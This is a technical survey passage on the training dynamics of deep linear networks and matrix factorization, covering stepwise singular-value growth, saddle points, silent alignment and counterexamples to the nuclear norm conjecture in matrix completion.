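When two targets are close together, depth 2 needs a much smaller starting size than depth 3 to produce separate steps. Suppose we require the larger singular value to reach 90% of its target before the smaller one reaches 10% of its own. For targets 2 and 1, solving the equation gives a largest starting size of about 0.0007 at depth 2 and 0.014 at depth 3. For targets 1.1 and 1, it gives about $3.5 \times 10^{-21}$ at depth 2 and 0.00009 at depth 3. No one would choose a starting size of $3.5 \times 10^{-21}$ in practice, so a depth-2 run can fail to show steps even though the theory predicts them for a small enough start.

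### Plateaus are saddle points

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The plateaus in the example lie close to such points. Suppose both layers equal the diagonal matrix with entries 2, 0 and 0, so that the product has entries 4, 0 and 0. The remaining errors are 2 and 1, in the second and third entries. The gradient for each layer is the error multiplied by the other layer, which is zero in those two entries, so the gradient is zero even though the loss is still 2.5.

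If the second diagonal entries of the two layers take small values $a$ and $b$, their part of the loss is $\tfrac12(2 - ab)^2 \approx 2 - 2ab$, which falls when $a$ and $b$ grow together and rises when they have opposite signs. For the third entries, it is approximately $\tfrac12 - ab$, which falls half as steeply. Near the saddle, the component with the largest remaining error therefore grows fastest. In general, the loss falls most steeply from the saddle along the top singular direction of the gradient matrix.

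The gradient is zero at any point where each of the three components is either at its target or at zero. There are eight such points: the solution and seven saddles. A run that starts with all three components equal and tiny passes close to only three of the saddles: the origin, the saddle with the 4 in place, and the saddle with the 4 and the 2 in place. The loss falls in steps from 10.5 to 2.5, then to 0.5, and finally to 0.

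More layers make the saddle at the origin flatter, so singular values take longer to start rising. With three layers, the loss of one component near the origin is about $\tfrac12\mu^2 - \mu abc$. This has no downward curvature at the origin because its lowest-order non-constant term contains the product of three small numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$.

### From special starts to random ones

Before implicit regularization attracted interest, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the solved curve in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance). Such a network learns the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and the time it takes to learn each singular component is inversely proportional to that component's strength. The derivation assumes special initial weights for which the components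 do not interact. They also trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with a 1,000-dimensional description. Its curves followed the formula fairly closely, with some delay while the components competed.

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, proved that the singular values rise in separate steps in the limit of small $\alpha$. Every rise comes later without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks, so they measured time in units of $\tfrac12\ln(1/\alpha)$. In those units, the curves converge to step functions that jump at $1/\mu_i$. Between the $k$-th jump and the next, the product matrix converges to the best fit of rank at most $k$. They proved the same for gradient descent with finite steps, provided the step size is small compared with the gaps between targets. For targets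 4, 2 and 1, any step size below 0.125 is enough.

Gidel and colleagues' result requires the input correlations to have nearly the same singular directions as the input-output correlations, which is a weaker condition than whitening. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured a violation of this condition of about 0.03 for the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for ImageNet, while the violation of whitening was about 0.7 for all three. The result also requires the initial weights to be aligned with the data's singular vectors, and random weights are not aligned this way.

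Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, dropped both that requirement and balance. They conjectured that gradient flow from very small random weights passes near a series of saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a low-rank minimum. They proved only the first stage, from the origin towards a rank-one saddle, if the gradient at the origin has a single largest singular value. With up to three layers, this happens with probability 1. For deeper networks, they could guarantee only a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out training getting stuck. They did not prove the later stages, where a run might approach the next saddle along a direction that disrupts its escape from that saddle. Li and colleagues prove a similar first stage and also rely on an assumption for the rest. Both groups describe the whole path by a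 simpler procedure, greedy low-rank learning, which adds one rank at a time.

The later steps also appear in simulations. In *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, Cao, Qian and colleagues (2022) counted six plateaus, each followed by a sharp drop, as a depth-6 factorization reconstructed a 100×100 matrix of rank 6. They used RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts its step size, which took larger steps on the plateaus. Their theorem bounds the number of iterations by a quantity proportional to the rank but doesn't predict the number of drops, so the match between six drops and rank 6 remains an observation.

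### Directions settle before sizes grow

Random weights start with misaligned singular vectors. Their singular-value curves still look much like those from a perfectly aligned start, because the vectors align while the weights are still tiny.

Near the origin, the product is too small to affect the error, so each layer grows at a rate linear in the weights. In the symmetric case $W = UU^{\top}$, Li and colleagues compare this phase to power iteration, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix. After time $t$, the part of $U$ along the $i$-th eigenvector of the target has grown by a factor $e^{\mu_i t}$, where $\mu_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1, then by time 1 the first part of $U$ has grown 7.4 times as much as the second, and the ratio in the product is 55. But if the product started at about 0.000001, its largest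 singular value is still only about 0.003, and the loss has fallen by about 0.1%.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this silent alignment. For a two-layer linear network with a single output and whitened inputs, they found that alignment takes a time of about $1/s$, where $s$ is the strength of the target. The loss starts to fall at about $(1/s)\ln(s/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is here the scale of the initial weights. With $s = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, the loss takes about 14 times as long to start falling as the directions take to align. Without whitening, the directions keep changing while the loss falls, so the two stages are less separate. In deeper networks both times scale in the same way with the initial weights, so smaller initial weights no longer guarantee a wider gap, although Atanasov and colleagues still saw one in their experiments.

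In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) extended the analysis from one direction to a number proportional to the network's size. One layer starts at zero and the other starts with random orthogonal columns of squared length $2\rho$, so the layers are unbalanced and their product is initially zero. For small $\rho$, the singular vectors align in a time that does not depend on $\rho$, while the singular values stay near zero. The singular values then grow on a timescale of $\ln(1/\rho)$. By time $c\ln(1/\rho)$, the network has learned the target singular values above $1/(2c)$, as far as its width allows. This is the same rule as in the solved example, with $\rho$ in place of $\alpha$. It no longer requires an aligned start, but it still requires whitened inputs and two layers.

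Martin and colleagues recover separate saddles and plateaus in a small network. In a very large network, the targets are so close together that the steps merge and the loss falls smoothly, even though the singular values still grow in order of size. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence against claim 1, that singular values grow in an order set by training.

### One solution, many stopping points

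Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how long the plateaus last when gradient descent takes finite steps. They start every layer at the same small multiple of the identity and fit a fully observed symmetric target. For any depth of at least 2, their theorem gives a range of iterations in which the product matrix has nearly the same effective rank as the best rank-$L$ approximation of the target. The range starts once the top $L$ eigenvalues are close to their targets and ends when the next one is no longer negligible. If the $L$th and $(L+1)$th eigenvalues are too close together, the range is empty.

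Their effective rank is the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, rather than the entropy-based measure introduced earlier. In a depth-2 run on a 200×200 target with nonzero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, it started at 200 because all the singular values were equal, then dropped to 1 and climbed to plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6. For target values of 4, 2 and 1, this measure would plateau at 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the entropy-based one at 1, 1.89 and 2.60.

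When every entry is observed, only one matrix fits the data exactly, so a low-rank stage is temporary unless the target has low rank. In the example, changing $\alpha$, the depth or the relative starting sizes changes when each singular value rises, and can change their order, but every run ends with singular values 4, 2 and 1. Chou and colleagues concede that in this setting "one can hardly speak of regularization". The solved curves support claim 1 for a small enough start, but they cannot support claim 2, that the order decides which of many fitting solutions training reaches, because only one solution fits here.

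The order does affect the result if training stops early. A run with $\alpha = 0.000001$ gives a matrix of almost exactly rank 1 if stopped at time 2.6, and rank 2 if stopped at time 5. Stopping early can help when the target contains noise. Chou and colleagues took 100 images of the handwritten digit 1, added heavy noise to every pixel, and fitted the resulting matrix from small random weights. At depths 2 and 3, the images became much clearer midway through training, then grew noisy again as the smaller singular values rose. At depth 1, they stayed noisy throughout.

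The choice of stopping time determines how much noise is kept out. The matrix on each plateau is close to the best approximation of the target at that rank, so one could find it with a static rule, without any training.

Training could stop at a plateau by itself only if the matrix there already fitted all the data. Gissin and colleagues note that if a few phases of learning are enough to fit the data, the result has few nonzero components. This can't happen when the target has full rank and every entry is observed, but it may be possible when some entries are missing.

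## What happens to singular values in matrix completion?

Matrix completion has many exact fits, so it can test claim 2, that the order in which singular values grow decides which fit training reaches. The leading explanation in 2017 was static, and researchers first argued for an explanation based on trajectories by trying to show that the static one failed.

### The nuclear norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that gradient descent on a two-layer factorization finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps and starting weights are small enough. They studied symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, written $X = UU^{\top}$ with a square $U$, so the factorization does not limit the rank. More precisely, they conjectured that if gradient flow starts from $\alpha X_0$, where $X_0$ has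 full rank, and its endpoint approaches an exact fit as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, then that fit has the smallest nuclear norm of all exact fits with no negative eigenvalues. They expected the same for non-symmetric products $UV^{\top}$.

Their evidence was mostly numerical. In one experiment they took 300 random measurements of a symmetric 50×50 matrix of rank 2. A symmetric matrix of that size can have 1,275 independent entries. From a small start, gradient descent on $U$ reconstructed the matrix well, and the nuclear norm of the result almost equalled the minimum. With only 25 measurements, far too few for reconstruction, gradient descent still tended to find fits with a low nuclear norm. They also tested small problems exhaustively, with all 15 valid patterns of four observations in a symmetric 3×3 matrix and 10,000 sets of values for each pattern. After they discarded the sets that no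 valid matrix could fit, most runs from small starts ended near the minimum, and numerical error could explain the largest deviation.

They proved the conjecture only for measurement matrices that commute. In some of their larger experiments, there was a visible gap between the result and the minimum. They suggested that the starting weights might not have been small enough, that their approximation of gradient flow might have been inaccurate, or that the conjecture might need to be weakened.

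The gap also appeared on MovieLens 100K, a set of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Among matrices that fit the training ratings, the smallest nuclear norm was 8,391. Gradient descent on two factors reached 8,876, about 6% more, but its error on held-out ratings was lower, at 0.263 compared with 0.288. Without factorization, gradient descent gave a nuclear norm of 20,912 and an error of 1. Gunasekar and colleagues described this run as only a coarse approximation of gradient flow, so it's weak evidence against the conjecture.

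### Why the test needs few observations

We can use a training run to distinguish "smallest nuclear norm" from "lowest rank" only if the two rules give different matrices. In the earlier 2×2 example, with 2, 2 and 4 observed and the top left entry hidden, both rules give 1 for the hidden entry. If we change the observed 4 to 1, the lowest-rank rule gives 4, which makes the rank 1 and the nuclear norm 5. The smallest-nuclear-norm rule gives 1, which makes the singular values 3 and 1, so the rank is 2 and the nuclear norm is 4.

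In larger problems, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm and the fit with the lowest rank are the same once there are enough observations. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) notes that minimising the nuclear norm recovers a low-rank matrix with high probability from close to the minimum number of observations needed. When it does, both fits are the true matrix, so if training finds that matrix, we can't tell from the result which rule it followed.

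Arora and colleagues therefore varied the number of observed entries. They generated random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, revealed randomly chosen entries, and completed each matrix with factorizations of depth 2, 3 and 4. Every hidden dimension was 100, so the factorizations again did not restrict the rank. The learning rate and the standard deviation of the initial weights were both 0.001. They compared the reconstruction error, nuclear norm and effective rank of the results with those of the true matrix and the minimum nuclear norm solution.

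When many entries were observed, all the methods recovered the true matrix. When few were observed, minimising the nuclear norm no longer recovered it, and the factorizations ended at matrices with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. These differences were larger at depth 3 than at depth 2, while depths 3 and 4 were almost indistinguishable. The deeper factorizations also reconstructed the true matrix much more accurately than the depth-2 factorization. A smaller learning rate made no noticeable difference.

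Any exact fit has a nuclear norm at least as high as the minimum, so the higher nuclear norm is not informative by itself. The results' consistent deviation from the minimum towards low rank is stronger evidence. If gradient descent were only minimising the nuclear norm inaccurately, we would have no reason to expect its errors to lower the effective rank, or to lower it more at greater depth.

When Arora and colleagues initialized the depth-2 factorization with smaller random weights, its results moved towards those of the deeper factorizations. Smaller initial weights had no visible effect at depth 3 or 4. The depth-2 results at a standard deviation of 0.001 had therefore not yet reached the limit of small initialization that the conjecture describes. But the shift was towards lower rank rather than the smallest nuclear norm, which made the conjecture look less likely.

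### The trajectories

To see how the low rank arises, Arora and colleagues plotted the largest singular values of the product matrix during training at depths 1, 2 and 3. One task was to complete a rank-5 100×100 matrix from 2,000 random entries, about twice the 975 independent numbers needed to specify such a matrix. The other was to complete a 943×1682 table of MovieLens ratings from 10,000 entries, about 0.6% of the table.

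At depth 1, the singular values start at zero and rise together, as they do for a fully observed matrix. The hidden entries stay at zero, so the final matrix generally has high rank even if the true matrix has rank 5. At depth 2 or more, the hidden entries also change, as *Depth Without the Magic* (2021) illustrates for an 11×11 matrix.

At depths 2 and 3, the singular values barely moved at first, and then some rose quickly. This change was sharper at depth 3. Training ended with a few large singular values and many small ones, and the gap between the two groups was wider at depth 3. Arora and colleagues attributed this to the size factor in the singular-value equation.

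They concluded that standard regularizers, such as norms, might be too limited to describe implicit regularization, and that understanding generalization requires analyzing the trajectories. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Tensor Factorization* (2021) presents this as a conjecture that implicit regularization in deep matrix factorization cannot be stated as minimizing a norm, and that an explanation has to take the trajectories into account.

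The second part doesn't follow from the first. Even if gradient descent minimises no norm, a claim Razin and Cohen later supported with a proof, it could still follow some other static rule. An obvious candidate is choosing the fit with the lowest effective rank, which matches the completion experiments better than minimising the nuclear norm does.

### How much the curves show

The plots support claim 1, that singular values grow in an order set by training, because the curves separate at depths 2 and 3. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which singular values move slowly when small and quickly when large. A reviewer of the paper by Arora and colleagues did not see how the plots showed this. A curve that starts flat and then climbs could also reflect a change in the gradient component, so the case for the size effect rests mainly on the equation.

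The link between the curves and the outcome is also partly automatic, because a trajectory plot ends at the final singular values. If training starts near zero and ends at low rank, most of the curves have to finish near zero, whatever the reason. The plots add only the timing of the rises, and they cannot show whether different timing would have changed the outcome.

Comparing depths comes closer to an intervention, but in these experiments the starting size changed along with depth. Every layer started at the same scale, so deeper products started smaller. With 100×100 layers and a standard deviation of 0.001, a typical entry of the initial product is about 0.00001 at depth 2, 0.0000001 at depth 3 and 0.000000001 at depth 4. A smaller start by itself lowered the effective rank at depth 2, so some of the apparent effect of depth may have come from the starting size. The same doubt applies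 to *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024), which also set the scale of each layer to 0.001. In that experiment, deep factorizations of a rank-5 100×100 matrix avoided the overfitting seen in shallow ones when 30% of the entries were observed.

Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, addressed this by scaling the layers so that their product started at a similar size at every depth. They again completed a rank-5 100×100 matrix from 2,000 entries, now at depths 2 to 5. Deeper factorizations still ended at lower effective rank, so depth matters beyond its effect on the starting size. They also noted that the 2019 argument for a gap that widens with depth was "not fully formal", since it assumed that the singular vectors had stopped turning.

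### Same start, same fits, different depth

Shin and Yun proved the effect of depth for a family of problems in which the singular vectors never turn. The simplest is a 2×2 matrix with 1 in both diagonal entries and the other two entries hidden. Suppose the product matrix starts at

$$W(0) = 0.001\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 0.0012 and 0.0008, and that the layers are balanced and equal. The two diagonal entries stay equal throughout training, so the gradient is always a multiple of the identity. Both singular values then have the same gradient component, and the only difference between them is their size.

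Under gradient flow at depth 2, both singular values grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays at 1.5. At depth 3 or more, $\sigma_2^{-(N-2)/N} - \sigma_1^{-(N-2)/N}$ stays constant instead, so the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller increases as both grow. Training ends when the diagonal entries reach 1, at which point $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 = 2$. Solving these equations gives the following endpoints.

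| Depth | Hidden entries | Singular values | Effective rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.20 and 0.80 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.90 and 0.10 | 1.22 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.98 and 0.02 | 1.06 | 2 |

All four runs start from the same product matrix and have the same set of exact fits. Every endpoint also has a nuclear norm of 2, which is the smallest possible here because a matrix's nuclear norm is never less than the sum of its diagonal entries. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore doesn't distinguish between the endpoints. The way a singular value's growth depends on its size determines which one a run reaches.

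This is good evidence for the mechanism behind claim 2, although the changes in the two singular values overlap in time. As in the earlier single-measurement runs, we can calculate the endpoint from the depth and the starting point without following the path. The example therefore does not support claim 3, that no static rule predicts the outcome.

Shin and Yun also kept the depth and the data fixed and changed the starting point. They took factorizations already trained on 2,000 entries, revealed 1,000 more, and continued training, then compared these with new factorizations trained on all 3,000 entries from small random weights. At depth 2, the continued runs reached low rank less readily than the new ones, while deeper factorizations were affected much less. Both had the same available fits, so no rule that ignores the starting point can predict the depth-2 results. Shin and Yun's explanation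 is that a model that already fits most of the data has large weights and little left to learn, so it settles on a fit close to where it was. This explanation again relies on the starting point and doesn't require the whole trajectory.

### Stepwise growth without the lowest rank

Singular values can rise one after another without leading to the lowest-rank fit. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) showed this for depth-2 factorizations by varying which entries are observed. The observations are called connected if we can get from any observed entry to any other by moving between observed entries in the same row or column.

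One connected problem was a 4×4 matrix with a single hidden entry. The completed matrix has rank 3 if that entry is 1.2 and rank 4 otherwise. Large starting weights almost always led to rank 4. As the starting weights got smaller, the fourth singular value of the result kept shrinking while the other three stayed about the same, so the result approached the rank-3 completion. During training from a very small start, the loss fell in steps, and the matrix on each plateau was close to the best fit of its rank.

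The disconnected example was a 3×3 matrix with 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners, 5 in the middle, and the other four entries hidden. It has rank-1 completions, such as the vector $(1, \sqrt5, 3)$ multiplied by its own transpose. The singular values again rose one at a time from a small initialization, but training ended at rank 2. The middle entry shares no row or column with the corners, so at depth 2 its error affects a separate set of weights. Training first learned the corners, leaving the middle close to zero, and then learned the 5 as a second, unrelated component. The first plateau was therefore not the best rank-1 fit, which would have matched all five visible entries.

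At depth 2, stepwise growth leads to the lowest rank only if each step fits the observations well with the rank available so far. Bai and colleagues proved that training reaches a fit of minimum rank if it passes through the best fit at every rank on the way, but they did not prove that connected observations guarantee this. In their experiments on small matrices, connected patterns consistently led to the lowest rank. The 2,000 random entries in the 100×100 experiments average 20 per row and are almost certainly connected, which may be why the problem did not appear there.

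At depth 3 or more, the pattern of observations matters less. Every entry of the product depends on all the weights in the middle layers, so errors at unconnected entries still change the same weights. Shin and Yun completed 2×2 matrices of rank 1 from their diagonal entries alone, averaging over 300 random trials. Depth-2 factorizations failed to find low-rank solutions at any starting scale, whereas deeper ones with small initial weights tended towards rank 1.

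Even when the observations are connected, more than one matrix may have the lowest possible rank. Bai and colleagues observed six entries of a 3×3 matrix, with rows (1, 2, hidden), (3, 4, hidden) and (6, hidden, 5). The lowest possible rank is 2, and many completions have it. Depth-2 training converged to a rank-2 completion that did not have the smallest nuclear norm.

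## Could gradient descent simply be minimising a norm?

When few entries are observed, matrix completion experiments give results with lower rank and higher nuclear norm than the nuclear norm conjecture predicts. But the conjecture concerns infinitely small steps and starting weights, so experiments that use finite ones can't refute it. It has also been proved for some problems.

### Where the nuclear norm is the right rule

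Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues proved their conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning $A_jA_k = A_kA_j$ for every pair. Arora and colleagues extended the theorem to every depth. In their setting, each measurement is a number $y_k = \langle A_k, W\rangle$ with $A_k$ symmetric, and every layer starts at the same small multiple of the identity. If the endpoint of training approaches an exact fit as that multiple shrinks to zero, the fit has the smallest nuclear norm of all exact fits with no negative eigenvalues.

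The proof works because commuting symmetric matrices share their eigenvectors. In that basis every $A_k$ is diagonal, and so is the product matrix throughout training. Write $x_i$ for the diagonal entries of $W$, which start at $\alpha$, and $a_{ki}$ for those of $A_k$. The nuclear norm is then the sum of the $x_i$. For depth $N \ge 3$, integrating the singular-value equation gives

$$x_i^{-(N-2)/N} = \alpha^{-(N-2)/N}\left(1 - \sum_k \nu_k a_{ki}\right),$$

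where $\nu_k$ is proportional to the accumulated error on measurement $k$ and is the same for every $i$. The left side is positive, so $\sum_k \nu_k a_{ki}$ is below 1 for every $i$. If $x_i$ ends at a sizeable value although $\alpha$ is tiny, the bracket must be almost zero, so this sum must be almost 1. At depth 2 the solution is $x_i = \alpha^{1-\sum_k\nu_ka_{ki}}$, which gives the same two conditions in the limit.

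These conditions guarantee a minimum. For any other exact fit, with diagonal entries $z_i \ge 0$,

$$\sum_i z_i \;\ge\; \sum_i z_i\sum_k \nu_k a_{ki} \;=\; \sum_k \nu_k y_k \;\approx\; \sum_i x_i.$$

In the earlier example $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, the multiplier is $\nu = \tfrac12$. Every fit satisfies $\tfrac12x_1 + x_2 = 2.5$, so $x_1 + x_2 = 2.5 + \tfrac12x_1$, which is smallest at (0, 2.5). Depth changes how close a run gets to that point for a given $\alpha$, but not the limit.

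Commuting measurements are rare in matrix completion. In a symmetric matrix, measurements of two different entries commute only if the entries share no row or column index, as with entries on the diagonal. Bai and colleagues proved a related result without requiring commuting measurements. If the observations split into separate blocks and every block is fully observed, depth-2 training from a vanishingly small initialisation minimises the nuclear norm, again provided that it converges to an exact fit. In one of their examples, with rows (1, 2, hidden), (3, 4, hidden) and (hidden, hidden, 5), training found a completion with the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. Adding a 6 in the bottom left corner gives the connected problem from the end of the previous section, where training found a completion with the lowest rank but not the smallest nuclear norm.

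A second positive result covers problems with many measurements. As Arora and colleagues report, Li, Ma and Zhang (2018) in effect settled the conjecture for measurements with the restricted isometry property. This means that for some small $\delta$, every matrix $X$ of sufficiently low rank satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\|X\|_F^2 \;\le\; \sum_k \langle A_k, X\rangle^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|X\|_F^2,$$

where $\|X\|_F$ is the Euclidean norm of the entries.

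Under this property, two different low-rank matrices cannot both fit the data, because their difference would also have low rank, yet every measurement of it would be zero. As in well-observed completion problems, the lowest-rank matrix that fits the data is then also the one with the smallest nuclear norm, so the theorem can't distinguish between the two rules. Razin and Cohen mention a related setting in which only one matrix fits the data at all, so the conjecture holds trivially.

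Matrix completion lacks the restricted isometry property whenever an entry is hidden, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is the hidden one has rank 1, yet all its observed entries are zero. Li and colleagues note that the 2018 proof does not extend easily to problems without the property. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise accepts low-rank recovery under restricted isometry but calls the general nuclear norm conjecture false.

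### A different norm for each depth?

Deeper factorizations reach lower effective rank, so each depth may minimise its own function, which comes closer to rank as depth increases. Natural candidates are the Schatten-$p$ quasi-norms with $0 < p < 1$, which satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. Minimising one of these is the same as minimising $\sum_r \sigma_r^p$. At $p = 1$ this sum is the nuclear norm, and as $p$ falls towards zero each nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank.

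The theorem for commuting measurements, which holds at every depth, contradicts this guess. Arora and colleagues constructed commuting measurements for which the limit of training is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0. Adding a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 to the two off-diagonal entries in the first two rows keeps the fit exact and changes the nonzero singular values to $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. The nuclear norm remains 2, but for $p = \tfrac12$ the sum of the singular values' square roots falls from 2 to 1.93 at $\epsilon = 0.5$, and towards 1.41 as $\epsilon$ approaches 1. The endpoint is therefore not even a local minimum of any Schatten quasi-norm with $p < 1$, however deep the factorization.

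This argument relies on starting from a multiple of the identity. The earlier 2×2 problem, with 1 in both diagonal entries and the other two hidden, has the same kind of fits and shows this dependence. From a multiple of the identity, the two singular values stay equal and training ends at the identity matrix at every depth. From a start with slightly unequal singular values, training at depth 3 ended near rank 1, and a smaller start of the same shape would end even closer to rank 1. That endpoint has a nearly minimal Schatten quasi-norm. A defender of the guess could therefore reply that the argument needs exactly equal singular values at the start, which random weights almost never produce.

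Arora and colleagues concluded that the commuting case is probably a poor guide to the general one, because the results of their completion experiments varied with depth, while the theorem's result is the same at every depth.

### A hidden entry that grows without bound

Razin and Cohen found a completion problem that rules out every norm and quasi-norm. The observed entries are $W_{12} = W_{21} = 1$ and $W_{22} = 0$, and the top left entry, $x$, is hidden. The determinant is $-1$ for every $x$, so the two singular values multiply to 1. Their difference is $|x|$.

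| Hidden entry | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Every exact fit has rank 2, but the effective rank falls towards 1 as the hidden entry grows. The nuclear norm and all the Schatten quasi-norms are smallest when the hidden entry is 0. A low norm therefore requires a small hidden entry, while a low effective rank requires a large one.

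With balanced layers and gradient flow, the determinant keeps its initial sign, as shown earlier. If it starts positive, then Razin and Cohen point out that

$$W_{11}W_{22} - W_{12}W_{21} > 0$$

throughout training. Suppose training has already fitted the two 1s and brought $W_{22}$ down to 0.01. Then $0.01\,W_{11} > 1$, so the hidden entry is above 100. When $W_{22}$ reaches 0.001, the hidden entry is above 1,000. (If $W_{22}$ approaches zero from below, the hidden entry goes to minus infinity instead.) As the loss $\ell$ falls, the size of the hidden entry is at least about $1/\sqrt{2\ell}$.

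Every norm of $W$ diverges as $|W_{11}|$ grows without bound. By the triangle inequality, the norm of $W$ is at least $|W_{11}|$ times the norm of the matrix with a single 1 in that position, minus the norm of the matrix containing the other entries, which stay bounded. The same argument works for quasi-norms with an extra constant. Meanwhile, the effective rank tends to 1, its infimum over matrices that fit the data exactly.

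A positive starting determinant is common. If the entries of a random matrix are independent and symmetric about zero, flipping the sign of one row leaves their distribution unchanged but reverses the determinant's sign, so each sign has probability one half. The same holds for a product of random layers. Shrinking the initial weights doesn't make a positive determinant less likely, because it leaves the sign unchanged.

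The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that it does for depth 2 when the product matrix starts at $\alpha$ times the identity with $\alpha \le 1$. In that case, the hidden entry diverges slowly. Once the 1s are nearly fitted, the product-matrix equation implies that the entry grows roughly like $(6t)^{1/3}$, so it reaches 10 at about time 200 and 100 at about time 170,000.

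The experiments used factorizations of depth 2, 3 and 4, with random initial layers that were either balanced or drawn independently. Each initialization was redrawn until the determinant had the required sign, which took two attempts on average. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.0001 or after 5 million steps. At a loss of 0.0001, the determinant argument implies that the hidden entry is above about 70. In training, the entry did grow as the loss fell. All the runs at first followed the same curve of hidden entry against loss, then left it at different points, after which the entry grew less for the same fall in loss. Factorizations of depth 3 and 4 followed the curve for much longer than those of depth 2.

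A likely reason is that finite steps disturb the balance between layers, and without balance the determinant can change sign. Razin and Cohen extended the theorem to slightly unbalanced layers, but their result holds only for a limited time or until the hidden entry is large. Ignoring constants, a comparable guarantee requires an exponentially smaller imbalance at depth 2 than at depth 3 or more, which fits the experiments.

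A similar result holds for any nonzero values $z$ and $z'$ in place of the two 1s and any $\epsilon$ in place of the 0, provided that the determinant starts with the same sign as $zz'$. If $\epsilon = 0$, the hidden entry still diverges. Otherwise it stays finite in the limit, but its absolute value is at least $|zz'/\epsilon|$. With values 1, 1 and 0.1, a run that fits the data from a positive determinant ends with a hidden entry of at least 10 and a nuclear norm of at least 10.1, while the smallest possible nuclear norm is 2. Razin and Cohen extended the construction to larger matrices and saw the same growth.

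As they acknowledge, this still does not formally refute the nuclear norm conjecture. The conjecture assumes that training approaches an exact fit, but in the original problem the hidden entry never converges. As first stated, the conjecture also compares only matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and no such matrix fits the original problem, because a determinant of $-1$ requires one negative eigenvalue.

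### A rank-1 fit with fifty times the smallest norm

Li and colleagues refuted the conjecture in its original form with a symmetric 4×4 matrix. The observed entries above the diagonal are 1 and $R$ in the third and fourth columns of the first row, and $R$ in the third column of the second row. Their mirror images below the diagonal are also observed, and everything else is hidden. For $R = 100$, two of the completions are

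$$M_{\text{norm}} = \begin{pmatrix}100&1&1&100\\1&100&100&1\\1&100&100&1\\100&1&1&100\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{rank}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&100&1&100\\100&10{,}000&100&10{,}000\\1&100&1&100\\100&10{,}000&100&10{,}000\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has eigenvalues 202, 198, 0 and 0, so its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm is 400, the smallest possible. The second is the vector (1, 100, 1, 100) multiplied by its own transpose, so its rank is 1 and its nuclear norm is 20,002.

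Depth-2 gradient flow converges to the second completion as the start shrinks to zero. From a tiny start, the component along the top eigenvector of $-\nabla\ell(0)$ outgrows the others, as in the stepwise learning described earlier. Li and colleagues proved that if this component reaches an exact fit by growing alone, gradient flow converges to that fit as the start shrinks. Here it reaches $M_{\text{rank}}$, so no error remains to make a second component grow. Unlike the 2×2 problem, this one meets the conjecture's assumptions, because the limit exists and fits the data exactly.

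The refutation concerns the limit of small initialization, and when $R = 100$ the initialization must be extremely small to approach that limit. The two largest eigenvalues of $-\nabla\ell(0)$ are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the second component initially grows almost as fast as the first. The product matrix would have to start at around $10^{-199}$ for the first component to be even 100 times larger than the second by the time the first reaches a size of about 100. $R = 3$ is a more practical example. The eigenvalues are about 3.5 and 2.5, and the same ratio requires a start of a little under $10^{-6}$. The two nuclear norms are then 20 and 12, so the conjecture still fails, though by less.

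### Lowest rank as a rival rule

In both counterexamples, gradient descent favours low rank over low norm, so Razin and Cohen suggested that minimising rank describes implicit regularization better than minimising a norm. But "choose the fit of lowest rank" is also a static rule. It predicts rank 1 in the 4×4 problem. If we replace rank by effective rank, it also predicts the divergence of the hidden entry in the 2×2 problem. These examples are strong evidence that gradient descent is not simply minimising a norm of the product matrix, but they do not establish claim 3, that no static rule can predict the outcome.

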